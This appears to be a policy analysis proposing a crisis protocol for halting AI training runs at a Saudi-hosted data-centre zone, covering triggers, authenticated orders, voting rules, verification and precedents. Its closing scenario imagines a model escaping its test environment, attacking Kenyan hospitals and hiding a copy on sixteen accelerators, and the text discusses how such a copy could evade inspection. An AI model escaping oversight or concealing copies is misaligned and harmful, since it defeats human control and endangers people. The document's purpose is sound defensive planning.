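Saudi Arabia would have reason to distrust a foreign halt order, even one that cited safety. After the June 2026 directive took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, the European lawmaker Christophe Grudler said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" and was willing to use it. The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk* describes a cable of 16 July in which the State Department told American diplomats to resist this view. According to the cable, a pause on narrow uses or a 30-day testing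 period was not a kill switch, and "there is no government 'magic button'".

As the cable says, the June order was limited, and Washington lifted it within three weeks. The ICC sanctions are better evidence for the host's fear. According to Steptoe, the State Department said openly that the 180-day licence was meant to give the Court's member states time to address American concerns, and that Washington might change its terms depending on their progress. Washington has shown some restraint in that case too. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar quoted by Cybernews, reads the communications licence as a sign that Washington may leave email running even when it sanctions an organisation in an allied country. He thinks the aim was to avoid helping Europe's campaign for digital independence. A host that buys most of its chips from America could not be sure of the same treatment during a dispute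 over oil prices.

The guest fears that Saudi Arabia would declare a false emergency, stop the run and then offer to restore power in return for the weights, cheaper access to the model or a larger share of the revenue. With the halt costing $18 million a day, the developer would feel pressure to agree within a week. A host could also try this in a genuine emergency by prolonging the halt after the danger had passed.

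The risk of someone stealing the model's weights depends on how the machines stop. Operators usually encrypt stored weights, but accelerators hold a readable copy while running, unless they use a protected mode called confidential computing. Cutting the power erases the readable copy. A guest should therefore be less suspicious of a complete power cut than of a Saudi order to freeze the job, leave the machines on and admit a technical team.

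The threat of retaliation gives the host some reason for restraint. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency-supply law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen, saying it feared the company's technology would leave Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. If Saudi Arabia seized a model's weights, the United States could stop the next delivery of chips, and other developers would hesitate to operate there.

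Narrow triggers would make both kinds of abuse harder. If a government may order a halt only for loss of control, an attack in progress or theft of the weights, and has to name the evidence, it cannot easily use a halt to settle a price dispute. But the next emergency may not fit the list, and officials may be unwilling to reveal how they know about it, as the Commerce Department was in June. For long halts, a list that is slightly too short seems less dangerous than one that is too broad, but for the first hour a broad list has the lower expected harm.

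An expiry date limits the cost of a false or dishonest order. A 72-hour halt would cost about $54 million, and a government would need new evidence to extend it. Expiry has the opposite effect under the ICC licence, where the sanctions take full effect if the talks fail and nobody extends the licence. When a halt order expires, the ban should end, but nobody should have to restart the run, since the developer may still have good reasons to keep it off.

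Somebody outside the dispute also has to judge the evidence. Perez thinks the central question in the June dispute was who should make the final judgment about the model's safety, and Anthropic and the government never agreed on an answer. Saudi Arabia will not accept an American agency as the judge, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Saudi court. An outside reviewer would probably be too slow to approve the first hour of a stop, but could decide within a day or two whether to extend it. For most alarms, the reviewer would need the activity logs and network records but not the decrypted weights, so the host would have no good reason to demand the keys.

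## What a crisis protocol agreed in advance should contain

Saudi Arabia, the guest state and the operator could settle many of these disputes before any AI chips arrive by adding a crisis protocol to the hosting agreement. They would probably be the first in the Gulf to do this, since no published agreement there is known to contain a clause for halting a model. The material Washington has published on its 2025 AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia mainly concerns investment, chips and the security of American technology, though the confidential chip licences for Humain and G42 might include a halt condition.

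The developer also has to sign the protocol, because it holds the credentials. The United States, as the developer's home state, can order the developer to stop even without joining the protocol, so the parties should at least give Washington the contact list.

### What companies already prepare

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how an AI company could prepare to restrict a model it has already released, and it borrows from cybersecurity practice. Before anything goes wrong, the company decides what would trigger a response, who may order it and what customers will use if the model is unavailable. Its staff can then block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use or shut the model down.

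In one scenario, a company raises the limit on how many requests users can send each hour, and people start running the model as autonomous agents. Journalists discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and similar customers on a list it drew up beforehand. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers.

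Companies and governments have since adopted parts of this approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 combined several of the 2023 paper's restrictions.

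But the paper assumes that one company controls access to a finished model. In the zone, two companies and at least two governments share control, and the most urgent task may be to stop a training run. The reporting deadlines don't help in the first hour, because a developer could meet California's shortest one and still report 23 hours after the run should have stopped.

### Who may trigger a halt, and on what evidence

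The operator and the developer should each be free to stop the training run without asking a government. The agreement should protect them from claims over any good-faith stop of up to 24 hours, because otherwise the operator will wait for somebody else to decide. Each state should name one duty office, with deputies and a phone that someone answers at night.

The parties should agree to a broader list of triggers for a short halt than for a long one. For the first 24 hours, the triggers should be loss of control, an attack in progress, theft of the model weights, and any other event likely to cause death or serious damage within a day. For longer halts, only the first three should apply.

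Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested when one government should warn another, and their thresholds could also trigger a halt. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold is better for a short stop because an official can apply it before anyone is hurt, while Chan's is a better reason to keep a training run stopped for weeks.

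Drafters should avoid triggers based on what a model might be capable of. Barnett and colleagues gave measurable capability thresholds only their middle grade for readiness, and two duty officers should not have to interpret a disputed test result during an emergency. One specific, recorded observation, such as a hospital's log of an intrusion from the zone's network addresses, should be enough for a first stop.

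The officers also need evidence that does not come from the developer. Perez argues that the law must settle whose knowledge counts in a decision to stop, and proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. In the zone, Saudi officials could read the power meters and the records of outgoing traffic. An evaluator appointed by the guest state could read the developer's monitoring logs and should be able to call either duty officer directly.

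### Whether one state is enough

The parties could let either state order a halt, require both to agree, or let the guest state decide, with the host state deciding only if the guest does not answer. To compare the risks of these rules, assume that each duty officer answers in time in 90% of cases, and that an officer who answers orders a halt in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms.

Each state then orders a halt in 72% of real emergencies (0.9 × 0.8) and 9% of false alarms. Assuming the two states act independently, they miss 8% of emergencies if either can stop the run (0.28 × 0.28) and 48% if both must agree (1 − 0.72 × 0.72).

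In the table, a missed halt is a real emergency in which the run continues, and a wrongful halt is a false alarm that stops the run. The last two columns assume that the officers always reach the same judgment, perhaps because both rely on the developer's logs, but that whether one answers the telephone does not depend on whether the other does.

| Default rule | Missed, independent judgments | Wrongful, independent judgments | Missed, identical judgments | Wrongful, identical judgments |
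|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state can stop | 8% | 17% | 21% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 48% | 0.8% | 35% | 8% |
| Guest first, host as fallback | 21% | 10% | 21% | 10% |

The better rule depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose ten in every hundred alarms are real, and a halt of any length prevents all the damage from a real emergency. Missing one causes $120 million of damage, about what WannaCry cost Britain's health service. The next table assumes independent judgments and adds the damage from missed emergencies to the cost of every halt, justified or not.

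| Default rule | Cost per 100 alarms, one-hour halts | Cost per 100 alarms, 72-hour halts |
|---|---|---|
| Either state can stop | $119 million | $1.43 billion |
| Both must agree | $584 million | $897 million |
| Guest first, host as fallback | $266 million | $1.16 billion |

On these figures, letting either state act is cheapest for halts of up to about 26 hours, the guest-first rule is cheapest for halts of about 26 to 40 hours, and requiring agreement is cheapest for longer halts. If a missed emergency cost $3 billion instead, letting either state act would be cheapest for halts of up to almost four weeks.

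A second opinion loses most of its benefit when the two officers' judgments are correlated. If both officers read the same logs and always agree, requiring both signatures for a 72-hour halt costs $1.17 billion per hundred alarms, slightly more than letting either state act alone. The second signature prevents few mistakes, and the protocol still fails whenever one officer does not answer.

The parties should therefore let either state stop the run alone for 24 hours. Extending the halt should require two of three votes, one from each state and one from an independent reviewer. If all three vote independently and are as accurate as the duty officers, this rule fails to extend the halt in 10% of real emergencies and wrongly extends it in about 3% of false alarms. Requiring both states to agree would fail to extend it in 36% of real emergencies, even if both states always responded.

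The reviewer could be a panel of three engineers, one chosen by each state and the third by the other two. Parties to large construction contracts often appoint a similar board at the start of a project, so that its members already know the site when a dispute begins. The guest state will still worry that Saudi Arabia could order one 24-hour stop after another, so the protocol should suspend a state's right to act alone for a year if the panel finds two of its orders unfounded.

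### Authenticating the order

The duty manager needs to know within minutes whether an order is genuine. A familiar voice is no longer good evidence. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Each state should sign its orders with a cryptographic key stored on a device in the duty office, and the operator should call back on a number from a printed list. This system has to run outside the zone's network, because a model that had escaped control might use that network to forge an order or an all-clear.

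The operator should pause the run before checking that the order is genuine, because a fifteen-minute pause costs less than $200,000. To discourage hoaxes, the operator could accept one unverified order a day and require a valid signature for any more. Officers from both states should sign any restart order, because a forged one could undo the halt.

Perez proposes that orders give reasons, lapse unless the authority renews them and state the conditions for resuming. A one-page form in the zone's protocol could require:

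- the office giving the order, and the time
- the event and the evidence for it, in two or three sentences
- what has to stop, with separate boxes for the training run, the deployed model, internal copies and the use of stored checkpoints
- the hour at which the order lapses
- what the developer has to show before it resumes

An officer in a hurry will leave boxes on the halt form blank, so the protocol should set a default. Where the form is blank, the operator should stop the training run and all internal copies of the model, lock the checkpoints and leave the public service running.

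### What the operator does first, and when the host may step in

The operator removes the machines from the job, closes the outgoing links that the order covers and calls the developer, which disables automatic restart and revokes credentials. If the deployed model must also stop, hospitals and emergency services on a pre-agreed list switch to their fallback. The agreement should require the operator to confirm the stop within fifteen minutes of authenticating the order.

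If it does not, Saudi Arabia should first be free to cut the network from outside. After another fifteen minutes, it could cut the power, using a switch that also stops the backup generators from starting, which might otherwise run for days on the fuel on site. In these circumstances, the agreement has to suspend the host's promise to maintain supply.

Officers should enter the site only as a last resort, unless people inside are in danger. The guest will want its representative to accompany them, so the protocol could give that person 30 minutes to reach the gate. Officers should operate only the switches marked on an agreed plan and film what they do. The protocol should forbid them to copy data or demand decryption keys, even in an emergency. This ban will reassure the guest more than a general promise of good faith.

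### What the parties preserve and how they verify the stop

According to Perez, none of the seven binding stop provisions fully specifies how the parties coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. In the zone, the parties need to keep the activity logs, the traffic records, the order itself and at least one checkpoint from the time of the incident. The operator should immediately send both states a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. With these hashes, the states can later check that the developer has not replaced the weights, even if it keeps them encrypted.

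Each state should verify the halt by its own means. Barnett and colleagues gave physical inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest grade for readiness. They gave software monitoring their lowest and warned that it may be easier to subvert.

A copy of the model running on sixteen accelerators would be too small to show on the power meters, and spot checks would probably miss it too. If each server holds eight accelerators, the zone has 31,250 servers and the copy occupies two of them. Inspectors who checked 1,000 servers at random would have about a 6% chance of finding either one. After a loss of control, the operator should therefore turn off every machine whose work it cannot account for, and check each one before turning it back on.

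### Expiry and restart

The first order should lapse after 24 hours and an extension after 72, and any further extension should require new evidence. If the reviewer has not decided when the first order lapses, the halt should continue until the reviewer decides, for up to 48 more hours. Otherwise the state that opposed the halt could end it by delaying the hearing.

The protocol should set conditions for restarting training beyond the end of the halt order. Anthropic's models returned in stages and on conditions in June 2026, but Perez notes that existing stop provisions contain almost nothing on this kind of reopening. OpenAI's hasty resumption in July shows the danger of restarting without such a process. The developer in the zone should have to state in writing what caused the incident and what it has changed. It could then run the model for a day on a small, isolated group of machines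 before restarting the full run.

The parties also have to decide what a state's silence means. If the earlier model played no part in the incident, 24 hours of silence could count as consent for that model. To restart the training run after a loss of control, the developer should need signatures from both states, or from one state and the reviewer.

### Who pays

The agreement should judge a halt order by what the officer could reasonably have known when giving it, because officers would hesitate to order a halt if their state had to pay for every false alarm, and might become careless if it never had to pay. If the order was reasonable, a shared fund should cover the cost of the idle machines for the first 24 hours. After that, the issuing state should pay if the reviewer finds it had no good reason to continue the halt, and the developer should pay if its own breach of the agreement caused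 the incident. A state that invented the emergency should pay all costs from the start.

The fund need not be expensive. At the assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, renting the whole zone costs about $6.6 billion a year. A 0.5% levy on that rent would raise $33 million, enough to cover one full-day halt and most of a second.

### What earlier arrangements delivered

The closest treaty model is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention that September, and it entered into force a month later. A state that has an accident must immediately notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any country that may be affected, and give the accident's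 time, location and nature. The Convention does not require any state to shut down a reactor. Each party must also name a contact point.

Even the duty to notify depends on the state admitting that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. No government reported an accident, and Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex was the source. A large group of European scientists concluded in 2019 that the release had probably come from the southern Urals, where Mayak is. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so a state could also argue that the Convention did not apply. The zone's protocol should therefore set its deadlines running when a victim reports a problem, without waiting for the host or developer to admit one.

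The Conficker Working Group shows what companies can do without a treaty. Conficker, a computer worm, began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Each day the infected machines generated a list of domain names and checked those domains for instructions from the worm's author. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to register or block the names first. A later version of the worm could generate 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred national and other top-level domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help.

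The group largely kept the worm's author from using those domains, but infected machines also passed updates directly to one another, and some received new software that way in April 2009. Millions of computers were still infected years later. The volunteers acted quickly because they already knew and trusted one another, which is a good reason for the engineers in the zone to meet before an emergency. But the volunteers could contain the worm and still not remove it, and the zone's parties might be in the same position if a model has been widely copied.

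The newest precedent is the US-China channel for AI incidents, announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one uses "SI", for President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

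The channel still seemed unfinished two months later. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next talks were set for 27 November. By 1 December, there were no reports that either government had announced the channel was working. Relations had also worsened by then. In WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, China accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment.

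Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold and probably dedicated technical staff. He thought such a channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information. There is some reason to doubt this, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

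A wider treaty on halts looks unlikely for now. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. A protocol for a single site should be easier to agree on, because all the parties want the business to continue. It should also be more useful in an emergency, because the channel between the United States and China is meant only to carry warnings.

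### The first 24 hours in the imagined zone

It is 3 a.m. on a Saturday in Riyadh, 1 a.m. in much of Europe and 4 p.m. on Friday in California. The new model has escaped its test environment during reinforcement learning and is attacking hospitals in Kenya. The earlier model is serving users normally.

| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Kenya's computer-emergency team calls the zone's duty number with the times and source addresses of the attack. The call reaches the operator and alerts both states' duty officers. |
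| 0:06 | The operator finds the same connections in its traffic records, blocks traffic to the hospitals and calls the developer. |
| 0:12 | The guest's officer has not answered. The Saudi officer orders a 24-hour halt to the training run, internal copies and the use of checkpoints. The operator takes the machines away from the job. |
| 0:16 | The operator authenticates the order by calling back. |
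| 0:25 | The developer has disabled automatic restart and locked the checkpoints. The power meters show a drop of hundreds of megawatts, and the operator confirms the stop. |
| 0:40 | Kenya reports that the attack is continuing from another address. The operator traces it to a copy of the new model on sixteen accelerators, in a hall that serves the earlier model. |
| 0:55 | The operator turns off that hall. Users of the earlier model move to copies elsewhere, and the attack stops. |
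| 1:30 | The guest's officer answers and receives the evidence that the Saudi officer used. |
| 4:00 | The operator sends both states hashes of the logs and checkpoints. |
| 6:00 | Inspectors from both states begin to account for every machine. |
| 12:00 | The developer gives both states a first written account and sends a copy to Washington. |
| 18:00 | The reviewer hears from both states and both companies by video. |
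| 23:00 | Saudi Arabia and the reviewer vote to extend the halt by 72 hours. The guest votes against, but two votes are enough. |
| 24:00 | The first order lapses and the extension takes effect. The earlier model stays online. |

If both states had needed to agree, the training run could have continued until 1:30. Because the order has a box for internal copies, the operator can turn off the hidden copy at 0:40 without asking for a new order.

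If the operator had authenticated the order at 0:16 and then refused to obey, Saudi Arabia could have cut the network at 0:31 and the power at 0:46. Leaving the machines idle for the full four days could cost up to $72 million.

### Drills

Unannounced telephone calls are the cheapest test. Once a month, someone outside the duty offices should call each state, the operator and the developer, and record how long it takes to reach a person who can authenticate an order. Some calls should be made on a Saturday, the only full day in both the Saudi and European weekends. The IAEA regularly tests its contact points in a similar way, and holds a full exercise every few years. The June 2025 exercise simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant.

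Drill messages have to look different from real ones. In June 2008, after a coolant leak at the Krško nuclear plant, Slovenia's regulator used the wrong form and told neighbouring countries that the event was an exercise.

The operator should stop the real training run for half an hour every three months. This would cost about $2 million a year, including the work lost since the last checkpoint, but it is the only convincing test of whether automatic restart stays off and the run resumes properly afterwards. Once a year, Saudi engineers should also cut the power to one hall while the generator lockout is active.

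Other drills should try to fool the staff. An inspector could send an order with an invalid signature, or start a harmless job on sixteen accelerators and see how long the operator takes to find it. In a tabletop exercise, organisers could give the two duty officers a mix of real and invented incidents, sometimes with the same logs and sometimes with different ones, and compare their decisions.

The parties can then replace the assumed probabilities with measured ones. If each officer answers only six out of ten calls in time, a rule that requires both to agree will miss at least 64% of real emergencies, however good their judgment is.
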